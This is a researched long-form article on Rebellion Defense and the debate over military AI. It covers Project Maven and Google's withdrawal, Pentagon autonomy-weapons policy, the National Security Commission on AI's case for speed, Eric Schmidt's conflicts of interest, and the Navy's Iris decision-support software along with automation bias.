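# Rebellion Defense and the argument over technology companies building military AI

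## Project Maven and the Google protest, 2015 to 2019

Rebellion Defense is a software company in Washington, D.C., that sells to military and national security agencies. Chris Lynch, who had run a technology team inside the Pentagon, founded it in 2019 with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply commercial AI to drone footage, and Google decided to let its contract lapse. Supporters of military AI still argue that the Pentagon must adopt commercial software quickly or lose its lead over China. Critics answer that fast adoption weakens human control over the use of force and makes it harder to find out who is responsible for a mistake. Rebellion's founders built the company on the supporters' view.

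### The Defense Digital Service

Lynch's Pentagon job existed because the department had drifted away from the companies that employ the best software engineers. *The rise of the military-technology complex*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, retells the usual account of how this happened. At a dinner in 1993, William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, warned roughly two dozen defence executives to expect catastrophic cuts, and their firms merged until five large ones dominated the business. Meanwhile, Silicon Valley's new companies found consumers and other businesses better customers than the government, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance made them distrust it as well.

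Ashton Carter, defence secretary from 2015, hired Lynch that year to set up the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists recruited from industry. Lynch had no family connection to the military or government and was known at the Pentagon for wearing a hoodie. According to Defense One's *Pentagon’s Former Top Hacker Wants His Startup to Inject Some Silicon Valley*, his team tackled old bottlenecks in the department's computing and ran successful bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find and report security flaws. The first, Hack the Pentagon, ran in 2016 and produced 138 reports that officials judged valid and worth paying for.

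The team also helped Pentagon leaders launch the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a plan to buy cloud computing for the whole department from a single supplier for up to $10 billion over ten years. Lynch told Defense One that a 16-year-old with a credit card could rent computing power that almost nobody in the department could get, and that complicated ways of supplying it were "a terrible idea". Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, but Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. The department later divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

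Lynch left in April 2019. The Pentagon later folded the service into its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and the service then stopped operating independently, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. In April 2025 Chatterjee reported in Politico that nearly all the remaining staff were resigning under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led. According to Newsmax (2025)'s summary of the Politico story, all 14 members of the team were leaving. The director, Jennifer Hay, planned to go by 1 May, 11 others were taking a deferred resignation offer, and the last two were also leaving. Hay said that she and her staff had expected to help automate the Pentagon and bring in AI, but had been sidelined. A Pentagon spokesman said the larger office would take over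 their functions.

### What Google's software did in Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) draws its account of the project's early history from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, had the idea of using AI to process drone video. To show Work that this was possible, a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration convinced Work, and Cukor then enlisted startups and large companies, including Google and Microsoft, with orders to have something working in the field by the end of the year.

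The method is ordinary computer vision. People label the objects in a large number of still frames, typically by drawing a box around each vehicle or person. Engineers train a model on the labelled frames until it can place similar boxes on new footage. In the field, the model marks what it detects in drone video. An analyst then decides whether each mark is correct, since an apparent truck may be only a shadow, and whether the object matters.

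American military doctrine divides an air strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing means establishing exactly where something is, and targeting means choosing a weapon and getting a decision to use it. Maven at first helped with finding and, to some extent, with fixing and tracking. An analyst's report could then go to a commander, who would weigh it against other intelligence and the rules of engagement before ordering an attack. Several people were therefore involved between the output of Google's model and a strike, but the model still affected where they looked and so what a commander might decide to attack.

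Early results were poor. The team met its deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia, where special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later resumed using the software with a contractor's help, and Kraus reports that during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Yet more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, so it relied heavily on human review. The programme still spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

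### The protest and the Pentagon's answer

Google's role became public in March 2018, after employees had begun arguing about it internally. Some of them wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which opened with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 employees had signed the letter by early April, when The New York Times published it, and the total later reached about 4,000. Around a dozen employees resigned.

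Google's managers had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that the military could easily use the software for those tasks once Google delivered it. They also argued that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its technology to a customer, and that it would lose its users' trust and its appeal to recruits because of the contract. They did not accept similar work by Microsoft and Amazon as an excuse. Their argument about later uses mattered most for what followed, because they could object that nobody at Google controlled what Maven became part of without having to show that Maven was a weapon.

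The Pentagon's public position was that Maven assisted people. Cukor had said in July 2017 that AI would complement the human operator and would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon. Later replies were sharper and questioned Google's loyalties. Work, by then out of office, argued in June 2018 that the analysis might save the lives of Americans, allies and civilians, and he criticised Google for running an AI centre in China while refusing to help its own military. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. Those are serious charges of inconsistency, but they do not answer the employees' point about later uses, which Cukor's words "any time soon" partly concede.

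Google gave way on 1 June 2018, when Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The wording left room for argument, since software that labels trucks in a video does not have injury as its main purpose, whatever the user does with the results. That October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It dropped the commitment on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

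The protest changed Google's actions but had much less effect on the Pentagon's. Kraus notes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. The Maven team kept using them afterwards while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, later built the programme's main platform.

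Some people inside Maven believe the refusal led to deaths. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI on drone feeds. That claim seems hard to establish. An Air Force review later found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, and a good detector might have flagged the child in time. But the analysts' basic error was mistaking an aid worker for a bomber, and a model that marks cars and people would not have corrected that. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how".

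### Decision support, autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The assurance that Google's managers gave their staff rests on the distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons. Decision-support software, such as Maven in 2018, sorts, ranks or predicts for a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A drone that searched an area and fired at whatever matched its stored description of a tank would be an autonomous weapon, even if it ran the same detection model as Maven, because no person would have to act between the detection and the attack.

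Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, when he was deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The version in force during the Google protest was *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in May 2017. It required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to pass rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic operational tests. The directive expressly did not apply to unarmed, unmanned platforms. On a plain reading, then, it did not cover a surveillance drone whose video went through Maven's models, and Google's employees could not have looked to it for reassurance.

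The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and keeps the phrase about human judgment. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon's news service, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that senior officials must review some systems before development starts and again before they are fielded. The procedures are also meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a limited area and allows an operator to stop it.

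The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each attack, or settle how much judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for leaving that ambiguity in place. On a loose reading, an officer exercises enough judgment by switching on a ship's missile defences and letting them engage whatever comes in. The Pentagon's practice might show how it interprets the phrase, but DefenseScoop (2026) found that it had said little about which weapons have gone through the review.

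Decision support raises a different problem, because a person can be present and decide very little. One officer told Manson about agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should count targeting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In July 2026, the law and policy journal Just Security carried a more cautious proposal to tighten the existing categories without an overhaul. Even the wider CSIS definition would not cover the case of the officer pressing "accept", since a human does intervene, but it would cover the same software if that step were removed.

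The directive is being revised. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

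Congress may write part of the policy into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase about human judgment and makes it more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The same committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Hegseth is not waiting for the bill. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his staff intend to have a new four-star command for unmanned systems in initial operation by 1 October 2027, and that the secretary can delegate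 powers he already has if Congress does not legislate.

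## The founding of Rebellion and the case for fast adoption, 2019 to 2021

### Founders and investors

Lynch started Rebellion with Nicole Camarillo and Oliver Lewis in the summer of 2019, a few months after he left the Pentagon. Camarillo had been chief strategist at U.S. Army Cyber Command, and Lewis had been deputy director of Britain's Government Digital Service. They modelled the company on the Defense Digital Service, whose staff had put a plaque reading "Rebel Alliance" on their door.

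The founders told investors that Rebellion would be "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'" and "a modern day Manhattan Project", according to their pitch, which the journalist Jonathan Guyer quoted in The American Prospect. They planned three laboratories to apply AI to military and police work, protect large data systems, and build antivirus software. They seem to have used "unconstrained" to mean that the company's own engineers would not try to stop the work.

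The founders also promoted their contacts to investors. They described their recent knowledge of the Pentagon and Congress as a "substantial head start" and advertised Camarillo's post at Cyber Command, which she still held. One venture capitalist told Guyer that the pitch was weak because it offered no new product, only familiarity with Pentagon contracts and senior officers. Rebellion still raised $63 million in 2019, $13 million more than the founders had first hoped for. Lynch told Defense One that Venrock and Innovation Endeavors, Eric Schmidt's venture capital firm, had led the investment. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and James Murdoch's Lupa Systems also invested. Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive for a decade, joined the board.

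In September 2021 Rebellion raised more than $150 million at a valuation of $1.15 billion, according to Nextgov's *Defense Tech Startup Led by Former Government Leaders Reaches $1 Billion Valuation*. Insight Partners and Venrock led the round, and Innovation Endeavors and Lupa Systems invested again, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AI Startup Rebellion Defense Brings in $150M*. The company had about 160 employees by then. The valuation reflected investors' expectations, and outsiders had little else to judge the company by, since Lynch would not tell Nextgov who its customers were or how they used its software.

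### Lynch's case to engineers

Lewis told Defense One that a Stanford computer science graduate with offers from Microsoft and Netflix should see Rebellion as an alternative. People were free to optimise food delivery, Lewis said, but Rebellion offered the chance to defend democracy. Lynch wanted engineers to be proud of their work and not "get caught up in the drama" of whether to work with defence at all. He told Nextgov that he and his staff met every month to discuss projects they would refuse.

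That remark about drama comes close to criticising Google, and Guyer writes that Lynch went out of his way to attack the Google engineers who had refused the work. *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, by the entrepreneur Steve Blank, summarises a fuller argument that Lynch gave to students in a national security class. Lynch argued that somebody will build these systems for the world's armed forces, and that whoever does will decide how they are used, which will in practice become the accepted ethics. If the best technologists in a democracy stay away, he said, less capable people will build its systems, or countries with different values will take the lead and set the norm. On this view, the Google engineers gave up their influence by refusing the work.

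Lynch was right that refusal did not stop the work, because the Pentagon continued Maven after Google left. His claim that builders decide how a system is used is more doubtful, since the Maven team kept Google's algorithms running without Google. A supplier can choose what to build, how to test it and whether to bid again, but it can limit what the customer does afterwards only through contract terms the customer will accept. A startup that sells mainly to defence has less power to negotiate those terms than Google had.

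### The argument for speed

Schmidt had expected entrepreneurs to found companies like Rebellion, which he thought would be "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military" than Google's workforce was. He also chaired the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a 15-member advisory body that Congress created in 2018, so he could urge the government to buy from such companies. His vice chair was Robert Work, who had approved Project Maven. The Commission said in its interim report of November 2019 that debates over ethics and human control should not "paralyze AI development" (Breaking Defense, 2019). It published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021.

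Lynch and the Commission made much the same case. It has four premises:

1. AI will shape military power. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Written Testimony*, to Congress, warned that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missile raids or AI-enabled cyberattacks without AI of their own. Lynch told Nextgov that "the flawless execution of software and technology" would define military superiority.
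2. China is advancing. The Commission judged that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and could overtake the United States within a decade. Lynch said that he used to hear the phrase "near peer competitor" and now heard "peer competitors", which worried him.
3. The people who can build the software work in commercial firms. Lynch told Defense One that many of them might never serve in the military or the civil service. The Commission called the government's shortage of such people the greatest obstacle to buying and using AI.
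4. The Pentagon buys too slowly. A new supplier has to learn several sets of rules, Lynch said, including other transaction authority, a legal route for buying prototypes outside the standard procurement system. It must then find an official with a budget, who in turn must find a contracting office. The Commission complained in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* that the department was changing "without urgency" and still thought of war as a contest of massed forces and large platforms.

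They concluded that technologists in democracies should build for defence, and that the Pentagon should adopt what they build quickly. This conclusion also requires a judgment about values, since engineers in China could accept all four premises and conclude the same for their own side. Schmidt and Work made such a judgment in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

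The Commission wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant service members with basic digital skills who could use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The Commission asked the department to raise its spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). It also wanted non-defence spending to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work added perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip manufacturing, and they expected the total federal cost to reach hundreds of billions.

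To address the shortage of talent, the Commission proposed a Digital Service Academy and a civilian reserve of technologists. So the third premise can support training and hiring by the government as well as companies like Rebellion. Lynch had tried a small version of the government approach at the Defense Digital Service, and he founded Rebellion because he thought the department could never do it on the scale he wanted.

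### The Commission on autonomous weapons

NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and gave three main reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. First, states had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Second, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which governments were unlikely to allow. Third, Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that keep their word.

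Verification is the hardest of these problems to solve, because a software change can make a weapon autonomous without altering anything an inspector could see from outside. But the Commission did not always treat it as decisive. It urged the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and argued that such pledges could be stabilising even though nobody could verify them. A defender of the Commission could answer that the nuclear pledge would not change American policy, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would take away weapons the United States wants.

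Noel Sharkey, a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the Commission was ignoring warnings from the most senior AI scientists and that its approach would lead to grave violations of international law. Only around 30 countries backed a ban at the time, according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

The Commission said that a human commander or operator must authorise the use of an autonomous weapon, that its makers must have designed and tested it properly, and that a commander must remain responsible for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete it without approval for each step. How often it needs fresh authorisation depends on its surroundings. A weapon that operates in a city for a long period may need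 it more often than one underwater or in space, where conditions are more predictable and there are fewer people. The Commission thought that requiring approval for every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

It also expected better target recognition to save lives. It cited a study which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which American forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan. That figure doesn't measure how many of these errors software could prevent. Some may have been mistakes about who a person was, as in the Kabul strike of 2021.

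The Commission trusted the Pentagon's existing testing procedures, above all Directive 3000.09. That was a reasonable judgment about the rules of 2021, but the directive is departmental policy, which a later administration can rewrite. These conditions also barely cover decision-support software, which Rebellion came to specialise in. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent problem is now the spread of AI into many more kinds of military operation, rather than autonomy itself.

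### The objection to an arms race

Some critics rejected the Commission's picture of a race. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, saw a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft report, with AI replacing nuclear missiles as the deciding factor in future conflicts. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, complained that the Commission had concentrated on competing with China and failed to recommend specific protections for people whom AI might harm. Winters was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had asked the Commission for "express, binding limits" on the use of AI. Both criticisms are compatible with China investing heavily. A government that defines success as being first will tend to see time spent on testing and legal limits as falling behind its rival.

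The Commission partly agreed. It warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react so fast that people have little time to supervise them. But Schmidt and Work wrote that "we should embrace the AI competition". If the pressure to field weapons early is a danger, the United States adds to that pressure in Beijing and Moscow by moving faster.

In reply, the Commission argued that American restraint would not lead other countries to hold back. Russia and China had published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09, and Russia had already deployed ground robots in Syria that performed poorly. The Commission thought that talks and technical precautions could contain the danger. In November 2020 a group of arms control experts urged the Commission's representatives to keep nuclear decisions in human hands, to discuss escalation with Russia and China,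 and to build in "tripwires" that would stop an automated system from escalating without human approval. Klare reports that all of these ideas reached the final report in some form. They were real concessions, although the Commission gave them no budget, while it did set one for research.

The premises about talent and procurement hold up fairly well. Blank's account of the class ends with Deloitte Consulting winning a $106 million contract to build a common AI platform for the Pentagon. One award proves little, but it fits Lynch's complaint that established contractors have the relationships. The prediction about China runs to 2031, so nobody can judge it yet. Even if all four premises are true, they do not settle how fast the Pentagon should adopt AI, because a bad system also wastes time and loses lives. Maven met its first deadline with software that troops switched off, though supporters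 of fast adoption can fairly answer that it improved because soldiers kept using it.

### Schmidt's roles and the Biden transition

Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the defence secretary on technology, from 2016 to 2020, and the Commission from 2018 to 2021. Innovation Endeavors invested in Rebellion in mid-2019, while he held both posts. Rebellion's website gave no biography for Schmidt, who was a director, and linked his photograph to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board. At a Commission event that November, he sat beside a Google official and the general who had run Maven, and joked that he was probably the only person in the world who worked "with and for both of them".

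EPIC sued the Commission for its records after failing to get them by request. It won twice in court, which forced the Commission to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. From those pages, EPIC (2021) learned that Schmidt's ethics disclosure was 38 pages long, compared with about a dozen for most such forms. The Commission withheld the contents, so the public could not see what his many interests were.

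In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped to write AI laws without publicly disclosing his investments in AI startups, but it found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. Warren (2022), a Democratic senator, cited the story in a letter to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and suggested that the department might not have enforced its conflict-of-interest rules properly. She named Rebellion, which had won a place on an Air Force programme worth up to $950 million, and asked whether Schmidt had received any waivers. Her concern is compatible with CNBC's finding. The law bars advisers from taking part in a "particular matter" that affects their finances, and a recommendation that the whole government spend more on AI may be too general to count. Work defended the commissioners by saying that they watched for conflicts together and kept particular commercial interests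 out of their discussions.

After the 2020 election, two Rebellion employees joined Joe Biden's transition team, as many as came from Amazon and one more than from Google. Victor Garcia worked on the Defense Department's handover, and David Holmes worked on the handovers at the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. Only Garcia's assignment directly concerned Rebellion's business, and Guyer does not report that Garcia did anything for the company in that role. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, called it odd that a year-old startup had two people on the team. Oracle also had a stake in Pentagon contracts, and its chief executive, Safra Catz, sat on Schmidt's Commission.

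All this is a good reason to discount Schmidt's word when readers have to rely on his judgment, such as on how many billions the government should spend or how little time it has. It also makes the report's omissions more suspicious, especially the lack of binding limits. The other commissioners' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they included executives from Google, Amazon and Oracle, which compete for defence contracts. But anyone can check China's progress or the Pentagon's delays without trusting Schmidt. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he was pursuing business connections with China's AI industry while he warned Washington about it. That makes him less credible, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

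The order of events also counts against the idea that Schmidt took up the argument to help Rebellion. He was pressing the Pentagon to adopt AI before the company existed, and Work approved Maven two years before Rebellion was founded. But Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, so he had a financial interest in the subject from the start. He has kept up the campaign since the Commission closed. At a 2025 exhibition run by a nonprofit that he chairs and mostly funds, he asked for some government money to go to companies that build drone swarms, many of which were exhibiting there (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*).

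## Rebellion's products, contracts and accountability, 2021 to 2026

### The contracts behind the valuation

By September 2022 Rebellion had about 300 employees, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, but little public business to pay for them. Seven former employees anonymously described a toxic and disorganised workplace to Jonathan Guyer for his December article in Vox, *Inside the chaos at Washington’s most connected military tech startup* (2022). Two of them said the products were still not ready for the market.

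In early 2021 Rebellion won a $700,000 subcontract on Project Maven to analyse captured enemy material, such as data from combatants' phones. It pledged to put in five or six times that amount, or $3.5 million to $4.2 million, in the hope of winning more government work later. The founders had promised an "unconstrained" Maven, but former employees said that the terms of the subcontract and the amount of data they could use frustrated the developers. Two said that the company decided to stop. Rebellion told Guyer that it did not comment on specific contracts.

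The company kept a separate Maven-related contract, worth $650,000, to colour satellite images so that AI could label them more easily. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, hired it for similar work at $600,000. A former senior Pentagon official told Vox that the experiment failed and that the department discontinued the contract. Rebellion disputed this but did not give its own version. Guyer also obtained an unpublished contract that paid Rebellion $633,600 to help modernise surveillance systems for US Special Operations Command. Other firms on the project had larger shares.

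He found only about $5.5 million in public American military contracts for Rebellion in 2022, or about $18,000 per employee. Contracting experts told him that a company would eventually need around $100 million of government work to justify a valuation like Rebellion's $1.15 billion. BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had roughly $16 million that year. Investors pay for expected growth, so a low figure in a startup's fourth year does not prove that they were wrong, but Rebellion needed to grow very quickly.

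The $5.5 million is a minimum. Classified contracts do not appear in public records, and subcontracts are hard to trace because the government pays the prime contractor, which then pays the subcontractors. For example, Rebellion Defense's work on Project Overmatch, a Navy effort to share data across its forces, came through an engineering firm called Fuse. Rebellion told Vox that it had "paying customers across all of our products" but would not name them. The company may therefore have been doing better than it seemed. The public also cannot find out where its software is in use, for the same reasons.

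Nova, its cybersecurity product, had the best reputation among former staff. It automatically and repeatedly tests a customer's networks and web applications for weaknesses, which is very different from the battlefield AI that the founders had advertised. Three former employees told Vox that it worked, and the Naval Postgraduate School, Special Operations Command and the Air Force had bought licences. Two said that the military was not using any Rebellion product in the field, which the company disputed. Rebellion says it later won more business for Nova, including a 2024 subcontract to test applications on Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform.

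Rebellion shrank in 2023. The most detailed account available is *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, an online digest of a press investigation, so its figures are second-hand. According to the digest, managers had assured staff that Rebellion was nearly certain to win a Pentagon contract, worth tens of millions of dollars, for an AI tool to help with battlefield decisions. In March, Lynch told staff that the company would not get the contract, and it laid off about 90 people. He had forecast total contract value of between $50 million and almost $100 million for the year, but insiders put the real figure at about $20 million. By September, he had left at the board's request and the British operation had closed, months after Britain's Ministry of Defence had selected Rebellion's software.

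A Rebellion spokeswoman said that the Pentagon had not awarded the contract to anyone, and blamed the difficulty startups have in selling to the department. Lynch's old complaint about procurement was the same, and it may well be part of the explanation. But the founders had sold investors on their knowledge of how the Pentagon buys, and they built a team for a contract they did not have. Best of AI's *How Rebellion Defense, the $1 billion military AI startup*, another digest of the same investigation, adds that many of the company's government contracts were free trials that agencies later dropped. The two digests differ on whether $7.2 million in publicly listed contracts covers one year or two. If it covers both 2022 and 2023, Guyer's count leaves only about $1.7 million for 2023.

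### How Iris works

Rebellion Defense (2023) announced that Ben FitzGerald would become chief executive on 1 January 2024. He had been executive chair since May 2023, while Barry Sowerwine was interim chief executive. The company said Sowerwine had raised annual revenue by half. FitzGerald had invested in Rebellion in 2019 and was a partner at Lupa Systems, one of its backers. He also knew the procurement system at least as well as Lynch did. According to Rebellion Defense's *Our Team*, he had held a senior job in the Pentagon's acquisition office and worked on Senate legislation that created new ways for the department to buy.

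In March 2024 the Navy office that upgrades ships' combat systems gave Rebellion a contract for Iris under other transaction authority. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reported that the contract covered two prototype phases and a production phase. In April 2025 the Navy extended the contract by 14 months, for an undisclosed amount, to put Iris on two warships for tests in 2026.

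Iris runs on top of a ship's existing equipment, and Rebellion was adapting it to two combat systems, Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System. From the company's descriptions, it works roughly like this:

1. The ship's sensors produce tracks. A track is a running record of one object's position, speed and direction, together with any identity the object broadcasts.
2. Iris estimates what each object is, such as an airliner or an armed drone.
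3. It predicts what the object will do next.
4. It flags objects whose behaviour looks wrong, so that sailors look at them first.
5. It helps the crew to plan a response, including which weapon to assign to which target.

FitzGerald's example was an object that broadcasts the identity of a commercial airliner but is smaller than a passenger jet and moving very slowly. Airliners cruise at 800 to 900 kilometres an hour, so if the object is flying at 180, its speed is inconsistent with its broadcast identity and Iris flags it. It could be a drone posing as an airliner, or a light aircraft with a badly configured transponder. The crew still has to find out the reason for the mismatch.

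FitzGerald wanted similar checks for ships. Iris would flag any vessel travelling at 95% or more of its top speed, or an oil tanker moving faster than any tanker is known to have travelled. These checks hardly need machine learning, and one former engineer had complained to Vox that Rebellion did not "really have any AI products". That may be a fair criticism of the marketing, but simple rules make accountability easier because an investigator can later establish exactly why a rule flagged a ship. This is much harder with a trained model's prediction, and Rebellion says that Iris also uses machine learning.

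A sailor decides whether to believe a flag, and the captain, or an officer with the captain's authority, decides whether to fire. By then, Iris may have affected which tracks the sailor examined, how the sailor identified the object, where everyone expected it to go and which weapon came up first. Brent Sadler, a naval specialist at the Heritage Foundation, told Defense One that such software could let a crew concentrate on a few suspicious boats in a fishing fleet of 200. That helps when a crew is short of time, but the crew will then pay less attention to the other boats, and a hostile captain who learned of the 95% rule could avoid a flag by travelling at 94%.

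Iris is therefore decision-support software as long as a person orders each attack. But crews can also set Aegis to engage incoming missiles automatically, and neither Rebellion nor the Navy appears to have said whether Iris's labels could feed into that mode. If they did, a mistaken label could lead to a launch without anyone reviewing it.

Rebellion's *Modular multi-band radar*, a later product page, advertises data-fusion software behind Iris that tracks more than 16,000 objects at once and classifies threats with 99.7% accuracy. The page gives no test conditions. If a ship were tracking 16,000 objects, ten of them hostile, and the software were right 99.7% of the time about hostile and harmless objects alike, it would probably catch all ten but also label about 48 harmless objects as threats. Only about one alarm in six would be genuine. Real conditions would differ, and a crew would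 rarely have that many objects to deal with. Still, when threats are rare, even very accurate software can produce mostly false alarms, so the crew's judgment matters a great deal.

### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's advice when they have good reason to doubt it, a tendency known as automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with a task close to what Iris does. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

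People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' self-confidence, and being told that the adviser was highly competent or well tested also affected how much participants relied on the adviser.

A short training course on a tool like Iris could leave sailors with just enough knowledge to trust it too much, and they might trust it more if they have heard that it is proven. When Rebellion Defense announced the Navy extension in April 2025, it said Iris "continues to demonstrate combat readiness", although Iris's tests on ships were still a year away. The experiment is limited evidence about crews because its participants were members of the public with no lives at stake. Trained sailors might do better,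 or they might do worse when they are tired and have seconds to decide.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

Mistaking an airliner for an attacker has killed far more people than the reverse. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while some of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Software that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers, which is probably the best argument for something like Iris.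 But FitzGerald's example is of an attacker pretending to be an airliner, and a crew that has learned to look for such attackers may be quicker to doubt a real airliner. The Navy would need to test both kinds of error, with crews under pressure, to find out whether Iris makes passengers safer.

### Ethics principles and limits on customers

Former employees told Vox that Rebellion was building military technology quickly without rules on which governments could buy it or how they could use it. Some were unhappy that the company would not rule out agencies with a reputation for misuse, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. One recalled staff asking for pledges not to sell to law enforcement or to "the Saudis", and said that managers "wouldn't take any firm stance". Vox also described an office board for demonstrating facial recognition, which mostly showed the faces of people of colour,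 especially Middle Eastern people. Lynch's monthly meetings about which work to refuse do not seem to have produced a public list.

The company answered Vox by sending its ethics page. In the current version, Rebellion Defense says that humans should have "ultimate control" of its technology, that users should be able to understand and disable its products, and that each user should see only the data needed for the task. It promises to test for bias and to treat misuse as a product failure. It also says it will "press our customers" to act lawfully and ethically, but it does not exclude any customer.

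The page also endorses the Pentagon's five AI principles. These came from Schmidt's Defense Innovation Board, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, adopted them in February 2020. They require AI to be responsible, meaning that staff use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for it, and equitable, meaning that the department tries to minimise unintended bias. AI must also be traceable, so that staff can understand and audit it; reliable, with defined uses and tests to match; and governable, so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Rebellion's promises about data sources, unintended behaviour and disabling its products closely match what the Pentagon, its main customer, already asks for.

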